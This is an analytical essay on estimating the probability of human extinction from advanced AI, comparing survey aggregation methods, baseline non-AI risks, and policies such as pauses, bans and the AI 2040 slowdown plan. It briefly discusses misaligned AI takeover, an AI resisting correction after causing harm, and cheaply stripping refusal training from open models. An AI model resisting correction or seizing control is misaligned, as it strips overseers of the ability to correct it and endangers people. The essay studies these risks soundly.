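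Trusting everyone equally is the weak point, since one person's answer of 90% contributes 18 points of the 23.2% mean. If she deserves half as much trust as each of the others, the weighted mean is 15.8%. Using the median or the geometric mean also reduces her influence, but without requiring anyone to explain why she deserves less trust.

### Five answers from one survey

The choice of method made a large difference in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's 2022 essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that was considering how much to spend on AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's steps but assumed that artificial general intelligence already existed, so the answers come close to the conditional risk that the decision rule needs. They exclude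 disasters in which people deliberately give an AI catastrophic tasks.

To combine the answers, Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had used on the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. A computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each step, multiplied the picks, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds gave the headline estimate of 1.6%.

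Results below 3% are common because a low pick for one step can make the whole product small, and later picks can't raise it because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, if four steps each have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1%.

Readers questioned the averaging, and Bates calculated some alternatives in reply. These and the figures in the essay give five answers from the same survey.

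| Calculation | Risk | The surviving world with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average the direct estimates of the whole risk (geometric mean of odds) | 23.2% | has to be 26% better |
| Average each step (geometric mean of odds), then multiply | 18.7% | has to be 19% better |
| Average each step (ordinary mean), then multiply | 9.7% | has to be 7% better |
| Multiply each person's steps, then average (geometric mean of odds) | 2.3% | can be 0.7% worse |
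| Mix steps from different people, multiply, then average (geometric mean of odds) | 1.6% | can be 1.4% worse |

Building would need an improvement to justify it at the top three figures but not at the bottom two, even though nobody changed their mind about AI between them.

The survey is also evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. With the same kind of average, the risk was 23.2% when people estimated it directly and 2.3% when Bates multiplied the probabilities each person gave for the steps. A few very low answers explain part of the gap, since ten of the 42 people gave at least one step a probability below 10%. The comparison doesn't show which number is better. People may have been too reluctant to give the steps high probabilities, or, when estimating the risk directly, they may have forgotten how many things had to happen.

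Critics said that Bates should have used the ordinary mean of the 5,000 results, which is also about 9.7%. Suppose a coin flip determines whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. The chance of extinction is then 18%, which is the ordinary mean of the two, not the geometric mean. The puzzle about aliens is different because it concerns a number of civilizations. If a coin flip created either ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none. A risk of extinction is already a probability, so averaging it loses no information that matters to someone who has to act immediately.

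Mixing different people's answers can also make the estimate too low, because worried people tend to give high answers to several steps. Suppose one person gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. Mixing their answers adds two combinations of 9% each, and the mean falls to 25%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, but thinks a better statistician could fix this. After a reader suggested removing extreme answers, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

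Bates cares more about the spread than about the 1.6%, and defends this with an example. A homeowner hears that houses in her area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. She then learns that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for all the others. Her estimate for her own house may still be 10%, but she should now find out who wired it before deciding whether to sell.

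This is a good reason to investigate before building advanced AI, if somebody can find out whether the risk is high or low while there is still time to stop. But a spread of answers between people doesn't show how uncertain each of them is. Suppose 42 people think that something like a fair coin flip in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another 42 think alignment is equally likely to be so easy that the risk is 1% or so hard that it is 99%. Everyone would answer 50%, but only the second group would expect alignment research to tell them whether to build.

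## The risk of extinction if advanced AI is not built

Besides the risk of building advanced AI, the decision rule requires the baseline risk, the probability of extinction over the same period if nobody builds it. The calculations so far have used 3% only as an illustration.

The baseline is easy to forget because people tend to think of not building as the safe option. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing AI to Russian roulette because anyone who refuses to play roulette is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die somewhat later without it. His comparison is mainly about individuals, nearly all of whom will die of disease or old age within decades if medicine doesn't change. Those deaths don't count towards the baseline extinction risk because new generations replace the people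 who die.

No published survey or tournament seems to have asked directly for the probability of human extinction if advanced AI is not built. AI Impacts asked researchers only about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 2% from 142 people, but it has no obvious counterpart for five years without artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some researchers leave this risk out on purpose. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a decision tree in which humanity can die out only if transformative AI arrives, and they call the other branch "more of the same".

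The 2022 forecasting tournament came closest to estimating this risk. Superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and also 1% in a follow-up that asked them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. If those two risks are equal, then by the law of total probability the risk without general intelligence by 2070 would also be 1%. The experts gave 6% in both cases, which implies a 6% risk without it.

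Taken literally, this means neither group thought artificial general intelligence would affect humanity's chances of survival. That is hard to believe of the experts, since the AI specialists among them gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI alone. The figures are probably too rough for this calculation. They are medians from partly different sets of people, and some participants may have thought the follow-up question was about extinction caused by AI.

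### The substitutes

Without a direct estimate, one might take the total risk of extinction and subtract the part that comes from AI. The table shows the results for several sets of figures.

Toby Ord's estimates, from 2020, cover all existential catastrophes in the century up to 2120, although Growiec and Prettner describe them as the risk of extinction by 2100. Growiec and Prettner also report a Metaculus estimate from March 2026 of 5% for extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100, including about 3 percentage points from AI. The last row combines two separate Metaculus questions. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers all causes and had about 1,700 forecasters in November 2025. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) had 76 forecasters in October 2025.

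| Estimate | Event | All causes | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.62% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, 2021–2120 | 16.7% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Metaculus, two questions, late 2025 | Extinction by 2100; for AI, population below 5,000 | 1% | 2% | −1% |

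A probability can't be negative, so something is wrong with the last row, probably because different people answered the two questions. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, though, because a few thousand survivors might recover. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* had already criticized Metaculus forecasts on extinction for seeming to contradict each other, when the all-causes question stood at 0.3%.

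Another option is to use estimates for individual causes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022, later updated) collects Metaculus forecasts of near-extinction by 2100, meaning that at least 95% of people die within 25 years. The table compares its September 2023 figures with estimates from Ord and the superforecasters, which are for the same events as in the previous table.

| Cause | Superforecasters, 2022 | Ord, 2020 | Metaculus, September 2023 |
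|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 3.39% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

The three sources roughly agree about nuclear war, although Williams also lists a 2015 estimate by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that is about one-fifteenth of the superforecasters'. Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. His covers a wider range of outcomes, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The superforecasters also had less chance to discuss this risk with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so it asked about both engineered and natural pathogens in a survey outside the main tournament.

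Adding up the non-AI causes gives a much lower baseline than subtracting AI risk from the total. The superforecasters thought extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes was about a tenth as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their estimates for natural causes, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.09%, while subtraction gives 0.62%. The non-AI causes in the 2023 Metaculus figures, including nanotechnology and "other risks", add up to 0.27%, while subtraction using the 2026 figures gives 2%.

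### Why subtraction fails

Part of the gap may come from dangers that nobody listed. But subtraction can give the wrong baseline even if the list is complete.

Forecasters who estimated the risks of nuclear war and pandemics were predicting the actual future, which many of them expected to include advanced AI. Their estimates can therefore differ from the risk in a world without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks these dangers would have a 3% chance of causing extinction without advanced AI, and that there is a 50% chance it will be built. If she expects AI to lower that 3% risk to 1%, she should report 2%. If she expects AI to triple it to 9%, she should report 6%.

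Forecasters may not have considered how AI affects other extinction risks. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the Metaculus estimate for near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%, while the estimates for engineered pathogens and nuclear war stayed the same. Either the forecasters believed that AI makes no difference to these other risks, or they didn't reconsider them when they raised their estimate for AI.

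Subtracting AI risk from total risk also understates the risk without AI, because humanity can die out only once. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades, and a 20% chance that other dangers would do so by 2100 in a world without AI. If the other dangers only matter in the 10% of futures where AI hasn't already killed everyone, her total is 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 92%. Subtracting the 90% leaves 2%, a tenth of her 20% estimate for a world without AI. The error is much smaller when the risks are lower. If Ord's risks are independent, his figures imply a baseline of 7.4%, compared with 6.7% by subtraction.

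Adding medians causes a further problem, because the median of several people's totals can differ from the total of their medians. This probably isn't the main problem with the tournament figures, though. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If the estimates for every danger put people in the same order, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians would add up exactly to the median total.

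The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, doubts that the causes of an existential catastrophe can be neatly separated. Even before AI, he thought the chance of such a catastrophe in the coming century was much higher than 2%, because of risks like nuclear war and ecological collapse. He now expects AI to be involved in any such catastrophe because it will be involved in everything people do, and he imagines the survivors arguing about how much of a role it played. If generals start a nuclear war on the advice of an AI system, one forecaster may count it as a nuclear risk, another as an AI risk, and a third as both.

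Aaronson gives a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI plays a central role in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it plays a central role in saving humanity. Comparing two such probabilities could avoid the need to estimate the risk of extinction without advanced AI. If AI is as likely to prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen as to cause one that otherwise wouldn't, the risk is the same whether or not anyone builds it. Building it is then worthwhile as long as it doesn't make the surviving world worse. But Aaronson's numbers don't quite fit this calculation, because someone could expect AI to play a central role in saving humanity without believing that humanity would otherwise die out.

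A wrong baseline can reverse the decision. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% if general intelligence arrives. Against a 3% baseline, which was not their estimate, building AI would be justified even if it made the surviving world 2% worse. Against the 0.62% baseline from subtraction, AI would have to make the surviving world 0.4% better, and against the 0.09% baseline from adding up causes, 0.9% better. None of these baselines is reliable, but the last two come from the same group as the 1%.

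### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

The baseline also depends on how long a period the comparison covers. As long as countries keep nuclear weapons, there is some chance each year that they use them, so the total risk grows with time. A risk that accumulates like this is called a *state risk*. A *transition risk* comes from moving from one situation to another and ends once the change is complete. The distinction goes back to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which calls transition risk "step risk". In the heart patient's case, the disease is a state risk and the operation is a transition risk.

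If the probability of extinction each year is h, the risk over T years is

risk = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

An extinction risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, 7% over 75 years and 63% over 1,000 years. Growiec and Prettner point out that any constant annual risk h makes extinction eventually certain, after an average of 1/h years, which is 1,000 years at 0.1%.

Suppose building advanced AI carries a one-time 10% risk of extinction, and the state risk without it is 0.1% a year. The table shows how much better the surviving world with AI has to be to justify the 10% risk, depending on how AI changes the state risk.

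| State risk after building AI | Over 10 years | Over 75 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 10% better | 3% better | Can be 59% worse |
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 11% better | 11% better | 11% better |
| Doubles to 0.2% a year | 12% better | 20% better | Three times as good |

The length of the period matters only if AI changes the other dangers, because otherwise those dangers reduce the chance of survival by the same proportion whether or not people build it. The longer the period, the more such a change matters. Over 1,000 years, two people who agree about the 10% and the 0.1% can reach opposite conclusions because the first expects AI to remove the other dangers and the second expects it to double them.

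A caveat to the figures for 1,000 years is that this rule gives extinction a value of zero whenever it happens, so 900 good years followed by extinction have no value. A model that counts years of life would value that future quite differently.

A rate of 0.1% a year is also higher than most of the substitutes imply. Ord's 6.7% over a century is about 0.07% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.62% is about 0.008% a year. At the superforecasters' rate, the risk over 1,000 years is only about 8%. The rate may also change. Bostrom expects it to rise as people develop other powerful technologies. He also cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that we live in a "time of perils", when people can already build doomsday technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If the risk is 0.1% a year for a century and then disappears, the risk over 1,000 years is 9.5%, compared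 with 63% if the rate stays constant.

Some of the extinction risk from AI may persist after the transition to it. Growiec and Prettner argue that a system could start out with goals that suit humanity and still cause extinction much later, for example if its work had harmful side effects that nobody noticed at first and it then resisted correction. If so, part of the 10% in the example would be an annual risk, which would accumulate as the risk of nuclear war does.

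### Would advanced AI reduce the other dangers?

Many estimates of AI risk leave out the dangers that would remain after people build advanced AI. For example, Carlsmith's figures give a 9.9% risk from power-seeking AI if people have the means and incentives to build it. Using this as the whole risk of building AI assumes that AI removes every other danger. If the other dangers stay at 3%, the risk if AI is built is 1 − 0.901 × 0.97, or 12.6%. For building AI to be worth the risk, a surviving world with AI would then have to be at least 11% better than one without it, rather than 7.6%.

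Bostrom thinks well-aligned superintelligence would make the world much safer. It could advise governments on the likely consequences of their decisions, help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If he is right, the bottom left of the table above may be too pessimistic, and the top row may be closer to the truth.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries that superintelligence would increase the risk of extinction even if nobody loses control of it. He is concerned about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. We don't know of any such recipe yet. One candidate is mirror bacteria, which scientists would build from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Some researchers think immune systems would fail to recognize them. Superintelligence could speed up science so much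 that people quickly discover recipes they would otherwise have found centuries later or not at all.

Nielsen expects that training AI systems to refuse dangerous requests will fail as a safeguard, because militaries, open-source groups and others will want systems without such limits, and because people can remove the limits cheaply. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that modifying an open model for a few hundred dollars made it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks alignment research could increase the danger by making AI systems more attractive as products and so bringing superintelligence sooner.

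Nielsen takes more seriously the objection that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose and could do so again by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using AI for defense. He agrees that this will work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, and notes that defending against a weapon can be much harder than making it. He also admits that someone in 5,000 BCE would have expected a thousandfold increase in each person's destructive power to end in disaster, but that laws and institutions improved enough to prevent it.

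Nielsen's argument is also a reason to raise the baseline. It draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Nielsen (2023) discusses in more detail in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. Bostrom illustrates it by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. The hypothesis does not depend on AI, and Nielsen treats its truth as an open question.

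If a recipe for ruin exists, the comparison again depends heavily on the period considered. Suppose superintelligence would find the recipe within 20 years, and human scientists would need 300. Over the next century, only a world with AI faces the danger. Over 1,000 years, both worlds do, and which is safer depends on whether people could defend themselves better with superintelligence or with another 280 years to prepare. If human scientists would never have found the recipe, AI adds a danger that people wouldn't otherwise face.

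Mirror bacteria offer some evidence for both sides. Scientists were already working on parts of how to make them without superintelligence, which suggests that dangers of this sort would exist even if advanced AI were not built. But many of those scientists then recognized the risk, published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They had time to do so partly because progress was slow, and Nielsen fears AI would remove that advantage.

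### Giving up advanced AI forever

A world that never builds advanced AI might avoid extinction and still suffer an existential catastrophe, since that term covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's future. If most of what humanity could achieve depends on advanced AI, never building it would be such a loss, even if everyone lived in peace and comfort.

This argument requires the loss to be permanent and to include most of humanity's future. A pause of ten or even a hundred years wouldn't qualify if people built advanced AI afterwards. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. Someone who thinks that people could cure most diseases and build an excellent civilization without advanced AI can also regret giving it up permanently without calling that a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner describe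 catastrophes short of extinction even more narrowly, as cases where the survivors are stuck in a drastically worse condition and can no longer develop a civilization.

In the decision rule, the potential lost by not building AI belongs in the value assigned to a world that survives without AI, not in the baseline risk. If a surviving world with AI would be ten times as good as one without it, giving AI up loses 90% of the possible value. With a 3% baseline risk, the rule then favors building at any extinction risk below 90.3%. Also counting the lost potential as a catastrophe that is certain to happen if nobody builds AI would be a mistake, because the risk of not building would then be 100% and the rule would favor building even at a 99.9% risk of extinction.

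## Comparing risk under different policies

Anyone deciding whether to build advanced AI needs to know how each choice would affect the probability of extinction. Forecasters often instead estimate how likely extinction is once we learn that somebody made that choice. The two probabilities can differ so much that a policy that lowers the risk appears to raise it.

### Learning about a pause and imposing one

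Suppose governments might pause AI development, and forecasters don't yet know how dangerous it is. If development continues, there is a 30% chance that the world is alarming, with a 40% risk of extinction, and a 70% chance that it is calm, with a 4% risk. A pause would halve the risk in either world. Governments see more warning signs in alarming worlds, so they pause in 60% of them and in only 10% of calm ones.

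| World | Chance | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming, with a pause | 18% | 20% |
| Alarming, without a pause | 12% | 40% |
| Calm, with a pause | 7% | 2% |
| Calm, without a pause | 63% | 4% |

A forecaster who learns only that a pause happened should conclude that the world is probably alarming, because alarming worlds account for 18 of the 25 percentage points. Her two forecasts are

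risk given a pause = (18 × 20% + 7 × 2%) ÷ 25 = 15.0%

risk given no pause = (12 × 40% + 63 × 4%) ÷ 75 = 9.8%

Imposing a pause whatever the world was like would reduce the risk from 14.8% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 4%) to 7.4%, even though the previous figures make the pause look dangerous. Both pairs of figures are correct. Similarly, people who call an ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who don't, but calling one is still a good idea.

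The decision rule requires the second pair of figures. With those figures, going ahead without a pause is justified only if it makes the surviving world at least 8.7% better, whereas with the first pair it would seem justified even if it made the surviving world 5.8% worse.

The error can also make a pause look more useful than it is. Two rival governments that manage to agree on a pause may be unusually competent, and would probably handle AI better even without one. If so, the low risk that forecasters expect after a pause would be partly due to the governments' competence.

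In the 2023 project on cruxes, news of a law requiring safety tests wouldn't have changed either group's median estimate. Participants may have expected the law to lower the risk but also taken it as a sign that something had frightened the legislators, and the two effects could cancel out. The unchanged medians therefore don't necessarily mean that participants thought the law was useless.

Betting markets have the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system called futarchy, in which traders bet on how well things will go with and without a policy, and the government picks the option with the better forecast. The blogger Dynomight objected in 2022 that such prices reflect what tends to accompany a policy, which can differ from what the policy causes. In the example above, a government following the prices would reject a pause that halves the risk. Hanson replies that the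 bias arises only when the people who decide know something relevant that the traders don't. If everyone could see the warning signs before trading, the prices in an alarming world would imply a risk of 20% with a pause and 40% without one.

One remedy is to decide a small share of cases by lottery and ask forecasters only about those cases. The lottery's result doesn't depend on conditions in the world, so the forecasts would be the correct 7.4% and 14.8%. This works for decisions that a government makes hundreds of times. But the world will probably decide about superintelligence only a few times, and no government is likely to make that decision by lottery.

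Forecasters can still imagine that a lottery or some other outside force imposed the pause, and estimate what would happen next. Asking directly about an intervention is easy, but nobody can score the answers. The imagined pause may also differ from a real one. Companies and voters in a calm world would see little reason for a pause and might evade it. If the pause had no effect in a calm world, imposing it in every world would reduce the risk to 8.8% instead of 7.4%.

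A third method is to hold the background facts constant. Forecasters estimate the risk with and without a pause in an alarming world, do the same for a calm one, and weight the results by the current probabilities of those worlds, 30% and 70%. This gives the right answer if the two descriptions cover everything that affects both the danger and the chance of a pause. If they leave out something like the competence of governments, some of the bias remains.

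### What "not building" can mean

A company, a country and the whole world can each decide not to build advanced AI, with very different results. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would carry an 8% risk of extinction and its rivals' systems 12%. If it abstains, there is a 90% chance that the rivals build anyway. If they don't, only the baseline risk from other dangers remains, which is 2% over a century. The risk if the developer abstains alone is

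0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 2% = 11%

The table compares this with other policies. The last two rows need further assumptions, which are only for illustration.

| Policy | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| The developer builds first | 8% |
| The developer abstains alone | 11% |
| Everyone stops, and the halt holds | 2% |
| One country stops all its developers, and foreign rivals build with probability 50% | 7% |
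| Everyone waits ten years, then builds at a 4% risk | 4.2% |

The developer can agree that a worldwide halt would be safest and still argue for building first, because it can't choose a halt. Compared with abstaining alone, building is worthwhile even if it makes the surviving world 3.3% worse. Compared with a halt, building has to make the surviving world 6.5% better to be worthwhile. A critic who compares the 8% risk from building with the 2% risk under a halt may agree about every number in the table with a developer who compares it with the 11% risk from abstaining alone.

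The case for building first depends heavily on the 90% chance that the rivals will build. If that chance were below 60%, abstaining would be safer. The developer also has to assume that its own success would stop the rivals from adding dangerous systems. If there were a 50% chance that they built one anyway, the total risk after building first would be 13.5%, which is higher than the risk from abstaining.

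The usual reply is that every developer can reason the same way. Each may believe that its own system carries an 8% risk and everyone else's 12%, but they can't all be the safest. An outsider who trusted them equally might put the risk at 10% whoever builds. On that estimate, the risk from abstaining would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%, which is lower than the 10% from building, so the developer's case for building would disappear. The 90% chance that a rival builds is also partly a result of this reasoning, since some rivals will build only because they expect others to.

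On the original numbers, every developer prefers a halt, with a 2% risk of extinction, to building, with an 8% risk. Each would stop if it were sure the others had stopped, so a verifiable pledge that takes effect only when everyone signs might be enough. But a developer that also wants the money or power that comes from winning might secretly continue after the others had stopped, and only enforcement would prevent that.

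A single country has more influence than a company because it can stop all its own developers at once and may also slow foreign ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. He therefore thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he's wrong, and there is still a 90% chance that foreign rivals build advanced AI, a country that stops alone faces the same 11% risk as the developer.

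An individual who abstains may have almost no immediate effect. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, cites Joseph Rotblat, the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project after it became clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing an atomic bomb. Rotblat knew his departure wouldn't change whether the Allies built one. But he later cofounded and led the Pugwash conferences, which Nielsen credits with helping to bring about the nuclear treaties. A calculation like the one that gives 11% leaves out such effects. Nielsen says he isn't certain Rotblat was right. Another physicist, John Wheeler, regretted that the project hadn't moved faster, because an earlier bomb might have saved his brother, who died fighting in Italy in 1944.

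### A ban, a delay and a call to slow down

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. A draft treaty from their institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes how a ban could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system and track AI chips to check that countries comply. It would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe systems. The treaty would apply until development can proceed without risks such as extinction, so the ban is formally a delay of unknown length.

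In the version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries implemented it today. They also say that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. A government would therefore need to estimate how likely other countries are to join and keep to the agreement before applying the 2% row of the table to it.

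The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also from July 2026, proposes a delay with a planned end. The project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), both countries declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centers and stop all new training runs, while existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all of it public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, developers pause again to work on alignment. In 2040, they begin moving carefully to superintelligence.

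Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared this plan with the alternatives by estimating the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts each one starting in early 2029. The table shows these estimates as chances of a takeover. It also gives his estimate of the chance of a great future and the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. The figures come from Hamamoto's article, which a consulting firm published and AI helped write.

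| Plan | AI takeover | Great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

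These estimates are unusually useful for the decision rule because they compare policies. If a takeover counts as the loss and every other future as full survival, racing is the better choice only if the surviving world after a race is more than 2.9 times as good as the one after a verified slowdown. Under every plan, many of the futures without a takeover aren't great. If only a great future has any value, a great future after a race has to be more than 4.2 times as good as one after a slowdown.

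Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The figures may also mix the effect of a plan with the effect of the conditions that make it possible. A reader who imagines the United States attempting Plan A may also picture a cooperative China and a capable American government, which would help under any plan. A president deciding what to do in 2029 needs estimates that assume the same conditions for every plan.

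Other estimates of the risk under a slowdown differ from Lifland's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even Plan A carries roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Greenblatt (2025), who later became another of the six authors, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years of extra time, and at 75% if developers make almost no effort to prevent one. Cooperation greatly reduces the risk in both Lifland's and Greenblatt's estimates, but the remaining risk ranges from 7% to 28%.

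Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" is less specific about how long to wait. According to the news agency ANI, the essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The other two steps require rivals to take part.

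To compare a slowdown with the current race, we need an estimate of the risk under each. Amodei's earlier 25% estimate of things going very badly isn't enough to work out how much his proposal would help. A person could put the risk at 30% under the race and 5% under a slowdown, or at 25% under both, and supporting Amodei's steps makes much more sense in the first case.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed more specific ways to slow American companies. According to Hamamoto, its options include a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, and a rule requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would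 slow the race considerably. Such rules may be easier to accept than a ban because companies could keep selling AI.

### When a halt fails

An attempt to halt AI development worldwide may fail. In the developer's example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the halt collapses and the rivals then build at their usual 12% risk. The attempt has a total risk of 7%, slightly lower than the 8% from building first. But if the collapse starts a more reckless race with a 20% risk, the total is 11%. At that level of risk, the halt needs more than a two-thirds chance of holding to be safer than building first.

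Kokotajlo argues that the race would probably be worse after a pause collapses, because the world's supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause. Developers who resumed in secret could have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, and less time to notice mistakes.

*AI 2040* proposes that countries should lose this extra computing power if the agreement ends. China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily attack them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centers rather than let its rival seize them. One reader, the engineer Kyle Corbitt, doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if their government explained that it had offered the sites because they were easy targets.

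A halt can also fail gradually. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander calls the plan a wish list, and Hamamoto summarizes the weaknesses he sees in it. Around 1.5% of computing power might escape tracking. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need over a decade to turn that into a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then. Tracking would also stop working if ordinary university computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Alexander worries most that the slowdown will take too long and the agreement will fall apart. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years.

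*AI 2040* recommends a slowdown partly because it expects an indefinite shutdown to collapse within about a decade. During a shutdown, researchers would have to test alignment methods on less advanced systems, so the race might restart with little progress on safety. But *AI 2040* is sympathetic to a shutdown and says it might turn out better than the recommended plan. A shutdown is simpler, so regulators who don't understand AI well would be less likely to mishandle it.

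Soares prefers a shutdown because he expects alignment researchers working with AI to settle on wrong answers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that the plan probably wouldn't work as written but might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely. He and *AI 2040* therefore disagree about how likely alignment research is to succeed in the time a slowdown provides, and how likely a shutdown is to last.

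Strictly enforcing a ban on advanced AI is also dangerous. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and should fear a war less than a violation of the ban. His conclusion follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 1% would have to compare it with the risk that bombing a data center in a nuclear-armed country starts a nuclear war.

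Monitoring could also go too far. Nielsen thinks that keeping every superintelligent system safe forever seems to require all-seeing surveillance, and as the cost of building AI falls, a permanent ban might need something similar. If the surveillance led to a dictatorship that nobody could remove, the ban would have prevented extinction but caused another existential catastrophe. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen notes that surveillance has helped to prevent fires, epidemics and plane crashes. He hopes technical designs can limit the power of the people who run it, as with methods that let inspectors verify a warhead without learning how it works. He doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole system this way.

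### Does p(doom) hide the choice?

Nielsen calls p(doom) "badly misleading" because what happens to humanity depends on choices people can still make. He became frustrated with the term after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own decisions couldn't change the number. He thinks it is mainly useful as marketing, since a high estimate from a respected person may make others stop and ask why.

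The *AI 2040* estimates illustrate his point. Weighting each plan's takeover risk by the midpoint of the authors' range for that plan's likelihood gives a combined risk of about 61%, leaving out futures where none of the five plans happens. No plan in the table has a 61% risk. If the authors became more optimistic about diplomacy with China, the combined figure would fall even if their views about AI stayed the same. A president choosing between Plan A and Plan D needs the separate risk for each, which is 28% for Plan A and 75% for Plan D.

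In *Which Future?*, Nielsen also rejects the idea that technology follows a nearly inevitable path. So many advanced technologies are possible that people will never invent most of them, and institutions influence which ones they do. This is a good reason to question a developer's claim that rivals are 90% likely to build advanced AI anyway. But the argument is stronger for technologies nobody is pursuing than for superintelligence, which several companies are already trying to build.

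Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) estimates, even though his own warnings helped popularize them. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares exchanging them to the way people used to trade "insane made-up" dates for advanced AI at parties. To learn how someone thinks AI works, he suggests asking them for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" to prevent extinction.

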